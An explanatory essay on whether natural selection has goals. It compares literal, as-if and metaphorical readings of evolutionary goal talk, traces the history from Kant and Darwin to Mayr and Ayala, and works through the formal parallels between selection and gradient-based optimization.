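# Does evolution have goals? Literal, as-if and metaphorical readings of natural selection

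## How natural selection works and three ways to read talk of its goals

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because heritable differences between its members affect how much they reproduce. Charles Darwin set out the idea at length in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to explain how living things come to fit their surroundings so well. Before Darwin, the best available explanation of that fit was design by a benevolent creator. Darwin's theory explained the fit by births, deaths and inheritance instead, but biologists kept much of the vocabulary of design. They write that selection "designed" the eye, "favors" early breeding or "optimizes for" reproductive success.

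Selection has no mind or foresight, so it is not obvious what sentences about its goals mean. They may be true if the verb is defined carefully, or they may be useful idealizations, like the physicist's frictionless plane, or figures of speech. The choice matters because people draw conclusions from such sentences. Someone who hears that evolution "optimized" the human body may infer that the body is close to the best one possible, and whether that follows depends on how evolution works.

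### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behavior (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differences in reproduction). Parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity). While these principles hold, the population will change.

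The principles do not specify a mechanism of inheritance. Traits can pass through genes or culture, as long as those of parents and offspring correlate. The principles also do not specify why one variant does better than another, or require that resources be scarce. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and if one divides faster, its share of the population still rises.

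The things that vary need not be organisms either. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules evolved in a simple reaction mixture. An enzyme copied the molecules, and occasional copying mistakes produced variants. When the experimenters added a substance that inhibits copying, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original type took 4.1; without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. Nobody would credit a strand of RNA with an aim, and yet all three conditions hold in the mixture. (The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since turned the conditions into matters of degree, as a review of his work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains.)

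### Fitness, drift and adaptation

Fitness is the expected reproductive output of an organism or type in a given environment. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring over one life cycle, from relative fitness, which compares types within a population.

The definition needs the word "expected" because if fitness meant the number of offspring an organism actually left, "fitter organisms leave more offspring" would be true by definition. Opponents of Darwin's theory have long complained that it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, philosophers usually reply that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A fit animal may have bad luck and never breed, just as a fragile glass may never break. On this account, fitness helps to cause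 reproductive success, with some probability, and so can explain it.

Averages can still mislead about which type will spread. Suppose one type of organism leaves two offspring every year, while another leaves one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two a year. But over each pair of years the steady type multiplies by four (2 × 2) and the variable type only by three (1 × 3), so the steady type takes over. Cases like this are part of why biologists have so many measures of fitness. Modelers typically assign a short-term measure, such as expected offspring, and use it to derive a long-term one, such as the chance that a new variant spreads. Smith and colleagues show that the choice of long-term measure can change a model's conclusions. The claim that selection maximizes fitness therefore has no definite meaning without a specified measure of fitness.

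Genetic drift is chance change in the frequency of variants in a finite population. *7 Things You Should Believe About Drift and Selection*, by the philosopher Roberta Millstein (2007), distinguishes drift from selection by whether heritable physical differences are causally relevant to differences in reproductive success. They are in selection but not in drift. If a flood drowns half the beetles in a valley regardless of color, and green ones happen to survive more often, green has spread by drift. The exact definition of drift is still disputed (*Genetic Drift*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

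Drift also removes useful variants. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that, in a population of constant size, a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of escaping early extinction. A mutation that raises expected offspring by 1 percent thus disappears about 98 times in 100.

An adaptation is a trait that spread or persists because of an effect it had on reproduction. Being useful now is not enough to make a trait an adaptation. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) gives the example of noses, which hold up glasses only by accident, since holding up glasses did not help our ancestors reproduce.

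### A worked example

Imagine a population of moths, half dark and half light, living on sooty trees where birds more often overlook the dark ones. In each generation 60 percent of dark moths and 50 percent of light moths survive to breed. Survivors of both colors leave the same number of offspring, and every moth has its parent's color, as if moths reproduced asexually. Population geneticists use this rule for the next generation:

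p' = p × w(dark) / mean w

Here p is the share of dark moths now, p' is their share in the next generation, w(dark) is their survival rate, and mean w is the survival rate of the whole population, with each color weighted by its share. Survival can stand in for fitness because only the ratio of the two fitnesses matters, as the derivation in LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* shows. At the start, mean w is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, so p' is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55, or about 54.5 percent. Counting moths gives the same answer. If there are 500 of each color, 300 dark and 250 light moths survive, and 300 is about 54.5 percent of 550.

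The next generation starts at 54.5 percent, and the same calculation gives 59.0. For longer runs, it is quicker to use the ratio of dark moths to light, which is multiplied each generation by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After ten generations the ratio is 1.2 to the tenth power, about 6.2 to 1, and dark moths make up about 86 percent of the population.

The right-hand side of the rule contains only the present share of dark moths and the present survival rates, with no term for a future all-dark population. Suppose that the air clears after generation ten, the bark turns pale, and the two survival rates change places. The ratio of dark to pale moths then shrinks each generation by the same factor by which it had been growing, and by generation twenty the population is back at half and half. An observer who left after generation ten might well have reported that selection was trying to make the moths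 dark.

The same description is easy to apply to real populations. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with a strain of simian immunodeficiency virus that carried a gene from HIV. Twelve weeks after infection, the animal received a drug that targets the product of that gene. The amount of virus in its blood fell and then recovered, as a resistance mutation went from undetectable in week 13 to universal in week 20. Viruses with the mutation multiplied in the presence of the drug while the original strain declined, though one may be tempted to say that the virus evolved resistance in order to escape the drug.

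### Traits, organisms and the process

People attribute purposes in biology to three things, and a claim about one can be true while the same claim about another is false.

"The heart is for pumping blood" states the function of a trait. Biologists routinely make and test such claims, for instance about why gazelles leap when they see a predator. The statement does not ascribe a goal to the heart. As the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is.

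"The bird is trying to feed its young" is a claim about an organism. Colin Pittendrigh's word "teleonomy" covers this kind of end-directed organization without implying conscious purpose. Experiments can settle much about such claims. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which take detours around obstacles to reach their prey and appear to plan the route, but tests showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. An organism's target can also differ from the function of its behavior. Some freshwater plankton move up and down over the day in response to light, but the benefit that explains this behavior is probably something correlated with light level, such as safety from predators.

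"Evolution wanted humans to reproduce" and "selection optimized for X" are both claims about the process of evolution. Okasha holds that biologists who accept Darwinism must reject the idea that this process is itself goal-directed, but can still say that its products are. In a review of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson reports that Okasha draws a parallel distinction about agential thinking, his term for describing evolution in terms of agents with interests, goals and strategies. Okasha considers it well grounded when biologists apply it to evolved organisms, but often a source of confusion when they apply it to selection.

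It is easy to confuse the purpose of a trait with a goal of the selection that produced it. Hearts are for pumping, and selection produced hearts, but it does not follow that selection aimed at pumping. The claim that hearts are for pumping requires only a history in which animals whose hearts pumped better left more offspring, and that can happen without anyone or anything aiming at pumping.

### The three readings

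Take the sentence "Selection optimized the moths for concealment."

On the **literal reading**, the sentence is true as it stands, given a definition of optimizing that doesn't require a mind. Defenders of this reading need to state that definition, and it can't be very loose. According to Okasha, philosophers who tried to define goal-directedness by outward behavior have had great trouble excluding a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. If the marble optimizes too, we learn little about selection from the sentence. A definition would strongly support this reading if it excluded the marble, included selection, and identified concealment, rather than darkness or anything else that came with it, as what selection optimizes. It would count against the reading if selection often lowered the quantity it supposedly optimizes.

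Engineers who train a neural network choose an explicit quantity to reduce before training begins, whereas nobody chose one for the moths. A loss function gives this quantity, such as the average error of the network's predictions. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the network's parameters in the direction that most reduces the loss. For example, if a network has a single parameter x and the loss is (x − 3)², starting at x = 0 gives a loss of 9. A step to x = 0.6 cuts the loss to 5.76, and further steps bring it close to zero.

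On the **as-if reading**, the sentence is an idealization that gives correct predictions or explanations within limits its users can state. A biologist might ask which color a designer would choose to hide a moth on sooty bark, predict dark moths, and then check. A correct prediction supports the reading, especially if the biologist can say in advance when the method will fail, such as just after the bark changes color or in populations so small that drift outweighs a slight advantage. Unexpected failures count against the reading. Repeatedly adjusting the supposed goal to match whatever evolved also counts against it, because a method that can fit any outcome doesn't make predictions.

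On the **metaphorical reading**, the sentence only marks a likeness, and nobody may infer anything from it until someone restates it in causal terms. For the moths, the causal version is that birds ate a smaller proportion of the dark ones, so more of them bred, and their offspring were dark. This reading is supported by the wrong conclusions people draw from the original sentence. "Optimized" suggests that the moths are now as well hidden as moths could be, but selection acted only on the two colors that happened to be there. If people regularly drew correct conclusions from goal talk without restating it, the likeness would be useful for reasoning, and "metaphor" would understate its role.

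A person can read different sentences in different ways, taking "selection raised the share of dark moths" literally and "evolution wanted dark moths" as a metaphor. Okasha offers similar options for claims about the goals of organisms. Such claims may be objective fact, anthropomorphic bias or a valuable heuristic. Calling a claim biased is harsher than calling it metaphorical, because biologists may keep a metaphor as long as they can say literally what it means.

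### Darwin on his own metaphor

Darwin took the word "selection" from animal breeders. In 1857, before publishing the *Origin*, he sent an outline of his theory to the American botanist Asa Gray, who objected to his using the term "as an agent". In his reply, quoted in the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection*, Darwin said that he used the term much as a geologist uses "denudation". Without it, he would constantly have to write out a long formula about the tendency of slightly useful variations to survive the struggle for life and pass to offspring. That formula is the kind of causal restatement that the metaphorical reading requires.

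Some critics of the published book took the metaphor literally, and one argued that natural selection could not apply to plants because plants have no volition. Darwin answered in the third edition, of 1861. He conceded that natural selection, taken literally, is a "misnomer". He changed that word to "false term" in the 1869 edition, as the collation of the texts at Darwin Online shows. But he pointed out that chemists spoke of "elective affinities" although acids do not choose their bases, and that nobody objected when an author wrote that gravity rules the planets. Everyone knows what "such metaphorical expressions" mean, he wrote, and "they are almost necessary for brevity." He used the word Nature to mean "only the aggregate action and product of many natural laws".

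Some readers misunderstood the term "natural selection". In a letter to Darwin of 2 July 1866, Alfred Russel Wallace cited two recent critics who thought Darwin had failed to see that selection requires an intelligent chooser, or at least "thought & direction". Wallace blamed the term and Darwin's habit of personifying nature, and recommended Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" as a plain statement of the facts. He also thought the metaphor inaccurate, because nature kills off the worst variations more than it picks out special ones. In 1869 Darwin added Spencer's phrase to the heading of his fourth chapter, beside his own. The new phrase no longer implied a chooser, but it made the theory easier to criticize as a tautology.

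Darwin's defense clearly states the metaphorical reading, but his practice went somewhat beyond it. The outline he sent to Gray starts with what breeders achieve by selecting which individuals to breed from, then argues that a comparable power is at work in nature. One of his reasons for not replacing the term with "natural preservation" was that it would not bring "man's & nature's selection under one point of view". Reasoning from this likeness is closer to the as-if reading, and Darwin supported it by identifying a cause, the struggle for existence, that determines which individuals breed, as a breeder does, but without the breeder's intention. Some wild horses survive and leave foals and others do not, without anyone aiming for a faster horse as a racehorse breeder would.

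## Purpose in biology from Kant to Mayr

Darwin inherited an old disagreement about what makes a part of an animal "for" something. Plato had explained the order of nature by a craftsman who arranged the world for the best. Aristotle, without appealing to a craftsman, thought that an animal has its parts because its own way of life requires them, so the purpose lies within the animal. In the seventeenth century, natural philosophers began to explain motion by earlier causes alone, and many hoped to explain living bodies in the same way, but this proved harder.

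### Kant: purpose as a guide to research

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), rejected the popular practice of inferring a purpose in nature from the usefulness of one thing to another. Such usefulness shows a purpose only if we already know that the beneficiary was meant to exist, and we cannot learn that by observing nature. For example, snow in cold countries protects the crops and lets people travel by sleigh, and ocean currents bring driftwood to places that have no trees. Kant thought it arbitrary to conclude that nature provides for the inhabitants, because nobody can see why people have to live there in the first place.

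For Kant, the apparent purpose of an organism is internal. He provisionally defines a "natural purpose" as a thing that is both cause and effect of itself, and his example is a tree. A tree produces other trees of the same kind. It also produces itself, by turning water and soil into its own material as it grows. Its parts also sustain one another. The tree makes its leaves, but it will die if it repeatedly loses them. In a watch, one wheel moves another, but no wheel makes another wheel, and a broken watch does not mend itself.

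In ordinary physical causation the parts determine the whole, but in a tree the whole also seems to determine the parts. The only familiar way for this to happen is through planning. Kant's example is a house that brings in rent, which somebody built because they had the rent in mind. We therefore understand organisms by analogy with design, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design and autonomy* explains, though we have no grounds for believing that anyone designed them. The analogy is also poor, because a tree builds itself, while a house needs a builder outside it.

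Kant kept the analogy, but only as a "regulative" principle, which guides the people who study things, and not as a "constitutive" one, which describes what things are like. For example, anatomists who find an unfamiliar organ assume that it has a purpose and look for it. This regulative assumption directs their search without committing them to the view that somebody intended the organ. In sections 75 to 77 of the *Critique*, Kant writes that we do not observe intended purposes in nature but add them in thought.

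Kant resolved an apparent contradiction between two maxims in the same way. Under the first, we must judge all material things as products of mechanical laws. Under the second, we cannot judge some of them by those laws alone. The maxims would conflict if they described the world, but they are compatible as instructions, because a researcher can push mechanical explanation as far as it will go and still ask what a part is for. Kant even let scientists speak of nature's wisdom, economy and forethought. But he thought it "preposterous" to turn nature into an intelligent being on that account, and "presumptuous" for natural science to place an intelligent architect above nature.

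Kant's view is an early relative of the as-if reading, and Daniel Dennett's later account of the "stances" we take toward complex systems resembles it. But Kant thought human beings could not do without the idea of purpose, so for him it was not an optional idealization. He thought it absurd even to hope for another Newton who would explain a blade of grass by laws that no intention had ordered. The as-if reading also requires a way to tell in advance when assuming purpose would mislead an anatomist, and Kant gave none. His argument was about organisms, and it does not justify attributing goals to a process like selection, which nobody had yet described.

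Darwin was only partly the Newton whom Kant ruled out. He explained, without appealing to intention, how the parts of organisms came to suit their lives. But selection requires things that already grow and reproduce, and growth and reproduction were much of what puzzled Kant about the tree.

### Did Darwin abolish teleology?

Many biologists think that Darwin removed purpose from nature. On their view, the argument from design was the last respectable case for purpose in nature, and natural selection refuted it. The biologist Michael Ghiselin defended a version of this view in 1994 against the philosopher James Lennox, who had argued that Darwin was a teleologist. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, quotes Ghiselin's complaint that just about any professional biologist would find Lennox's use of the word "downright perverse".

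The opposite reading dates back to the debate about the *Origin*. In 1874 Asa Gray, the botanist who had objected to Darwin's talk of selection as an agent, praised Darwin for bringing natural science back to teleology. Darwin replied that the remark especially pleased him. Ayala (1970) agrees with Gray in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, arguing that Darwin accepted that eyes are for seeing and replaced a theological explanation of this fact with a scientific one.

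Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "teleology". Ghiselin uses it to mean the idea that ends cause the things that lead to them, which has no place in Darwin's theory. Lennox and Ayala use it to mean explaining a trait by what it does for the organism, which Darwin did constantly.

Neither reading implies that evolution itself has a direction. Many biologists believed it did in the decades around 1900, when confidence in natural selection was low. Orthogenesis is the belief that an inner tendency drives each lineage in a built-in direction. The philosopher Henri Bergson wrote in 1907 of an *élan vital*, or vital impulse, and the priest and paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin later described evolution as a climb toward a spiritual goal. If these views were right, "evolution wanted humans" might be close to literally true.

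The theory can be tested. If an inner drive had darkened the moths of the last section, they should have kept darkening after the bark turned pale. Ayala appeals to the fossil record, where trends are occasional, one group often replaces another, and most species died out without descendants. He also points to the different ways desert plants survive drought. Cacti store water in their stems and have spines instead of leaves. Other plants stay leafless until it rains, and still others pass the dry months as seeds and complete their lives in a few wet weeks. This variety is what we would expect if each lineage adapted through whatever variation it had, and it is hard to explain by a single inner direction.

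### Pittendrigh's turtle

By the 1950s few biologists believed in orthogenesis or vital forces, but the association of purpose with these ideas had made them wary of mentioning ends at all. Colin Pittendrigh, who studied biological clocks, made fun of this habit in a 1958 chapter on adaptation and behavior. He wrote that biologists were prepared to say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them.

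Pittendrigh thought biologists could describe behavior as directed at an end without claiming that the end causes the behavior. His colleagues avoided such descriptions because they assumed otherwise, and eggs that a turtle has not yet laid cannot cause it to climb a beach. Engineers had by then built machines that steer themselves toward targets, and nobody supposed that the future impact caused the steering. Pittendrigh proposed calling all such systems "teleonomic" so that biologists could identify the end of a behavior without implying anything about its cause.

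Hennig considers this separation of description from explanation the valuable part of the proposal. Naturalists had to notice that turtles come ashore to lay eggs before anyone could ask whether selection explains it, and the observation would still be true if the explanation turned out to be wrong. Hennig also found that the psychologist Floyd Allport had already used "teleonomic" in 1937 to describe people by what they habitually try to do, without supposing that a hidden trait causes the behavior.

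Pittendrigh unfairly blamed Aristotle's teleology for the idea that ends are efficient causes, the kind that bring things about. Hennig and Ayala both point out that Aristotle distinguished ends from efficient causes. For Aristotle, an end helps us understand a thing but does not bring it about.

### Mayr's program

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr took up the new word in 1961 and narrowed its meaning. For Mayr, behavior is teleonomic if a program controls it, and in organisms the program is in the DNA. In an extract from his essay in *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993), the archive of an email discussion group, he compares an animal acting on its genetic code to a computer programmed to respond to various inputs, and considers neither more purposive than the other. Mayr called this "a purely mechanistic purposiveness".

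Mayr (1974), in *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis*, adds that biologists lose meaning when they remove teleological language. His example is the wood thrush. "The thrush migrates in order to escape the winter" implies that something in the bird directs the journey, whereas "The thrush migrates and thereby escapes the winter" would be just as true if a storm had blown it south.

Mayr also sorted the things that people call end-directed:

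- A **teleomatic** process reaches an end state simply because physical laws take it there. *Teleological and Teleonomic* (2006), a summary of Mayr's definitions by Allen MacNeill, gives the examples of a red-hot iron bar cooling to the temperature of its surroundings and a rock falling to the ground.
- A **teleonomic** process owes its direction to a program, as when a fertilized egg develops into an adult or beavers build a dam.
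- An **adapted system**, such as an eye, is a structure that past selection shaped. Mayr did not count it as teleonomic, because an eye as such is not a process moving toward anything.

The marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is teleomatic in Mayr's terms. He could distinguish it from the turtle because his test was whether the system contained a program.

Natural selection has no such program. A turtle's DNA guides that turtle's development and behavior, but no code specifies what turtles will evolve into. Selection, Mayr wrote, "rewards current success but never sets up future goals". He therefore accepted talk of purpose in organisms but not in the process that produced them. The comparison with computers is a little misleading, since a computer's program comes from a programmer who has goals, whereas on Mayr's account the turtle's program comes from a history in which nothing had the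 goal of producing it.

The word "program" is the weak point, because development depends on more than DNA. In many turtles, for instance, nest temperature determines the sex of the hatchlings. If the genome is only one of several influences on how an embryo develops, "controlled by a program" is a less exact test than Mayr wanted. This objection does not undermine his denial that selection has goals, which requires only that nothing represents or specifies a future state of the population.

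### Ayala's defense of teleological explanation

Francisco Ayala, an evolutionary geneticist, saw no need to replace the word "teleological". In his 1970 paper, he calls an explanation teleological if it accounts for a thing's presence by what that thing contributes to the system it belongs to. He finds three kinds of case in biology. In the first, an agent consciously anticipates the end, as a person does when picking up a pencil to write. In the second, a mechanism holds a condition steady, such as the body temperature of mammals, which stays within a few degrees. In the third, a structure is suited to a task, as a hand is to grasping.

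The philosopher Ernest Nagel had argued that biologists can always translate teleological explanations into ordinary causal ones. "The function of gills is respiration" becomes roughly "Fish respire in water that contains oxygen, and they could not do so without gills, so fish have gills." Ayala accepts that teleological and causal accounts are compatible but thinks the translation leaves out the main point, since the original sentence also implies that fish came to have gills *because* gills serve for respiration. Biologists want to know this when they ask what an organ is for, and Ayala concludes that they cannot do without teleological explanation.

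Ayala proposes that a feature is teleological if it is useful to the organism that has it and if that usefulness explains why it is there. A pendulum at rest fails this test of utility, but the peacock's tail passes because it helps the bird find a mate. The pleasure the tail gives human visitors is accidental.

Ayala uses bacteria to show how a process without foresight can produce things that look designed. About one cell in 100 million mutates to resist the antibiotic streptomycin, and about four in 100 million mutate so that they can grow without the nutrient histidine. The chance that one cell has both mutations is the product of the two rates, or four in ten million billion, so such a cell is very unlikely even in a large culture. But if an experimenter adds streptomycin to a culture of two or three billion cells, about twenty or thirty resistant cells survive and multiply into billions.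 When the experimenter moves these to a medium with streptomycin but no histidine, about a hundred of them form colonies, and they have both abilities. The first round of selection had nothing to do with histidine, and only the experimenter, who chose the order of the two steps, had the final combination in mind.

Ayala goes further than Mayr by calling selection itself teleological in two senses: it produces end-directed organs, and its own end result, or goal, is greater reproductive efficiency. He denies that it tends toward any particular kind of organism, and he notes that it may end in extinction. Mayr objected in 1974 that a trend is not a goal. Ayala's own test seems to support Mayr. Gills exist because they helped fish to breathe, but selection does not occur because it improves reproduction, since it occurs whether or not the population benefits. Ayala's first sense is harmless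 because it only restates that selection explains organs like gills, but the second needs a separate argument that selection reliably raises some measure of fitness.

### Functions without a goal

In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers turned the idea behind Ayala's "because" into a definition. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied this definition to evolutionary history. On the resulting selected-effects account, the function of a trait is the effect for which selection favored it in the past. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because that is how ancestral hearts helped their owners reproduce. The pumping of earlier hearts explains why today's hearts exist, so no cause runs backward in time. A diseased heart that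 cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it defective. On this account, "the heart is for pumping" is literally true even though natural selection has no goal.

### The decline and revival of "teleonomy"

This work removed much of the reason for Pittendrigh's word "teleonomy". He had wanted to talk about ends without endorsing teleological explanation or vitalism. Philosophers were now arguing that one kind of teleological explanation was respectable, and vitalism had almost no defenders left.

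The word "teleonomy" had come to mean too many things, and Hennig traces how its meaning changed. Pittendrigh applied it to end-directed systems in general, and George Williams, in 1966, to the scientific study of adaptation. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod reserved it for living things, whose objective he took to be the preservation and multiplication of their species. Mayr limited it to processes directed toward a goal by a program. Ayala had warned in 1970 that replacing "teleology" with "teleonomy" would not settle what either word meant.

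Interest in purpose has since returned. After a Linnean Society conference on the subject, Peter Corning, Stuart Kauffman, Denis Noble and others edited the volume *Evolution "On Purpose"* (2023). Its introduction concludes that teleonomy is a fundamental fact of life and more than an appearance. Corning also argues that teleonomy helps cause evolution. Beavers that dam a stream create a pond, and the pond changes which traits help their descendants survive. In such cases, the animals' goal-directed behavior partly determines what selection favors.

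Darwinians accept that what animals do affects which of them survive, and Mayr counted dam-building among his teleonomic processes. Biologists do not know how much such behavior has shaped evolution over long periods, and they do not yet have models that could separate its effect from those of other factors. Even a large effect would not make selection goal-directed, because a beaver whose goal is to build a dam is not trying to make its distant descendants better swimmers.

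## The literal reading of selection as an optimizer

Someone who agrees with Mayr that no program sets goals for natural selection can still hold that selection optimizes. "The calculator divides" is literally true even though a calculator doesn't understand division, because dividing is defined by what a process does. If optimizing can be defined in the same way, "selection optimizes" may be literally true as well.

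### Selection as an algorithm

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett made the best-known argument of this kind, that natural selection is an algorithm. On his account, an algorithm has three features. It works in any material, as long division does in pencil or in electronic circuits. Each step is simple enough for a mindless device, and the steps always give the result if they are carried out correctly. Selection fits the first two features well. According to *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* (2024), Dennett's view covers anything that fits the logic of selection, and Spiegelman's RNA molecules evolved in a test tube though they were not alive.

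The guarantee fits less well, since chance removes most new mutations with a small advantage. That is a minor problem, because many computer algorithms also succeed only with some probability. A bigger problem is that a stack of sieves has all three features. If you pour mixed gravel through finer and finer meshes, the smallest stones end up at the bottom, whatever they are made of, but few people would say the sieves optimize anything. Dennett himself did not think an algorithm needs a purpose, and he denied that evolution is an algorithm *for* producing human beings. His argument shows that selection can work without a mind, but a literal reader still has to explain why it counts as optimizing.

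### Small targets in a large space

In *Optimization*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) defined optimization by how improbable its results are. To measure it, he ranks all possible outcomes by a preference ordering, which may be only implicit in how the process behaves, and calculates the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred. If that fraction is one in eight, the process exerted three bits of optimization, because 2 × 2 × 2 is 8. Twenty bits correspond to about one in a million. Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimization process because it retains chance mutations non-randomly. The obvious ranking for selection is by fitness.

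By this definition, a thing can be optimized without being optimal. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Better cars are possible, but almost no other arrangement of its atoms would be a car. A literal reader can therefore call the moths optimized without implying that no moth could be better hidden. The moths are a very weak case, though, because there were only two colors, so reaching the better one is a one-in-two result, or one bit of optimization.

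Eyes and wings are much stronger cases, because selection built them up over many steps. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, measures how much this matters with a puzzle adapted from Richard Dawkins. A lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and opens on the phrase METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. The phrase is one of 26²³ possible sequences, a target of about 108 bits. Someone who spun all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit it. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes when the letters must come right from left to right, and under two minutes when they can come right in any order.

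Arthur uses the lock to model how long an improbable structure takes to arise by small steps, and does not claim that evolution has a target phrase. The model depends on every step being worth keeping, so the shortcut would not work for a wheel that helped only once all the others were right.

Yudkowsky's definition of optimization also excludes some evolutionary change. One gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. Such a cycle does not count because no consistent ranking puts each winner above the variant it replaced.

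### Climbing a slope

Another definition requires no target. A process optimizes a quantity if it moves in the direction that improves that quantity, as gradient descent does with a loss. Selection between two types with constant fitness meets this definition exactly, and the proof takes a few lines.

Let p be the share of dark moths, and let r(dark) and r(light) be the growth rates of the two colors. In continuous time, the share of dark moths grows in proportion to how far their growth rate exceeds the population's average:

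dp/dt = p × (r(dark) − mean r)

The average is p × r(dark) + (1 − p) × r(light). Subtracting it from r(dark) leaves (1 − p) × (r(dark) − r(light)), and so

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × (r(dark) − r(light))

The last factor is also the slope of mean fitness. Raising p slightly replaces some light moths with dark ones, so the mean rises by the difference between the two rates. This gives the gradient form:

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × d(mean r)/dp

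We can check the equation against the moths by taking natural logarithms to convert the survival rates of 60 and 50 percent into growth rates. The difference is ln 0.6 − ln 0.5, or about 0.182. If half the moths are dark at the start, the equation gives 54.5 percent dark moths after one generation and 86 percent after ten, the same results as counting moths.

The slope stays at 0.182 throughout, but the population changes more slowly over time. At the start, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and the dark share rises by about 4.6 percentage points per generation. By generation ten, p(1 − p) has fallen to 0.12 and the rate to 2.2 points. If dark counts as 1 and light as 0, p(1 − p) is the variance in color, so the population changes fastest when it is most evenly mixed.

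In this model mean fitness cannot fall, because it rises at a rate of p(1 − p) times the square of the slope. The derivation depends on constant growth rates. If a color's success depends on how common it is, the gradient form no longer holds and selection can lower mean fitness.

### Lande's equation

Most traits, such as wing length, vary by degree. In the 1970s Russell Lande derived the corresponding equation for the averages of such traits:

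Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

- **z̄** is the list of trait means in the population, such as mean wing length and mean leg length, and **Δz̄** is how much they change in one generation.
- **W̄** is mean fitness. Its logarithm, **ln W̄**, measures proportional changes.
- **∇** stands for the gradient, a list of slopes. Each slope is how fast ln W̄ would rise if one trait mean increased and the others stayed the same.
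- **G** is a table of heritable variation. It contains the variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two traits vary together.

Suppose that an extra millimeter of mean wing length would raise mean fitness by about 5 percent, and that the heritable variance in wing length is 4 square millimeters. Mean wing length then rises by 4 × 0.05, or 0.2 millimeters, in a generation. With a variance of 1 it would rise by only 0.05 millimeters, and with no variance it would not change. Suppose also that leg length makes no difference to fitness but has a covariance of 2 with wing length. Mean leg length then rises too, by 2 × 0.05, or 0.1 millimeters. The population moves toward higher mean fitness, but its path depends on which variation it has.

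The philosopher Daniel Grimmer calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent" in *Direct From Darwin* (2026). In the gradient descent example from the first section, the loss (x − 3)² has a slope of −6 at x = 0, and the engineer multiplied that slope by a learning rate of 0.1 to get a step of size 0.6. G plays the role of the learning rate in Lande's equation.

Variation sets the step size because selection moves an average only by changing the proportions of the variants already present. Grimmer illustrates this with the descendants of a single asexual individual. At first there is no variation, so selection has no effect. Mutation then adds one unit of variance each generation, so the mean moves by one unit times the slope, then by two units times the slope, and so on while the variance remains small. Nobody chooses G the way an engineer chooses a learning rate. Strong selection uses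 up the variation it acts on, and mutation may take a long time to restore it.

### The same equations in machine learning

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the comparison to most of the methods engineers use to train models. Frank starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970:

change in mean trait = Cov(w, trait) + E(w × change in trait)

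Here w is relative fitness, a type's growth divided by the population average. The first term, the covariance of fitness with the trait, measures the change that comes from some types leaving more descendants than others. The second, an average over the population, measures differences between parents and their offspring. For the moths the second term is zero, since offspring have their parent's color. The first is 0.045, so the dark share again rises from 50 to 54.5 percent.

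From this Frank derives a general formula for a single step of change, Mf + b + ξ. The force f is usually the slope of performance, and the metric M rescales it. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. In natural selection M is the covariance matrix of the traits, so Mf is the change given by Lande's equation. In plain gradient descent M is the learning rate. Newton's method, an optimization technique, computes M from the curvature of the performance surface. Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks, computes M from the sizes of past slopes and adds momentum.

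Frank also shows that, of all equally large changes in frequency, as measured by a standard distance between distributions, the one selection produces raises mean fitness the most. To a literal reader, this looks like the evidence needed to call selection an optimizer.

But Frank describes the Price equation as notation, true by definition, and the general formula as "not an empirical hypothesis". In the equation, w measures how much each type actually grew, for whatever reason. In the earlier flood example, the beetles' fitness covaried with greenness and the change was efficient in Frank's sense, although green spread by drift. To exclude such cases, w has to stand for expected success, and whether color affected a beetle's chances is a causal question that can't be settled by the algebra.

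Grimmer makes a similar complaint, calling Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative", and starts from a model of evolution instead. In each generation of a large asexual population, fitness changes the share of every genotype, and mutation then spreads the offspring slightly around their parents. Grimmer divides this population into small groups and follows one. The group's mean moves by its variance times the slope of log fitness, which is a gradient step.

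Mutation keeps widening the group, so from time to time the modeler has to switch to a random part of it. The mean of that part differs a little from the mean of the whole, which adds noise. Grimmer calculates that the amount of noise must equal the variance that mutation adds, minus any increase in the group's own variance. With this noise, stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each slope from a random sample of the data, faithfully simulates evolution. So do many approximations of Newton's method, some after small adjustments.

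The Adam optimizer differs from natural selection because its momentum can carry a network across a region where the current slope is zero, whereas a population without fitness differences changes only by chance. Grimmer fixes this by letting momentum amplify the current slope but not move the network when the slope is zero.

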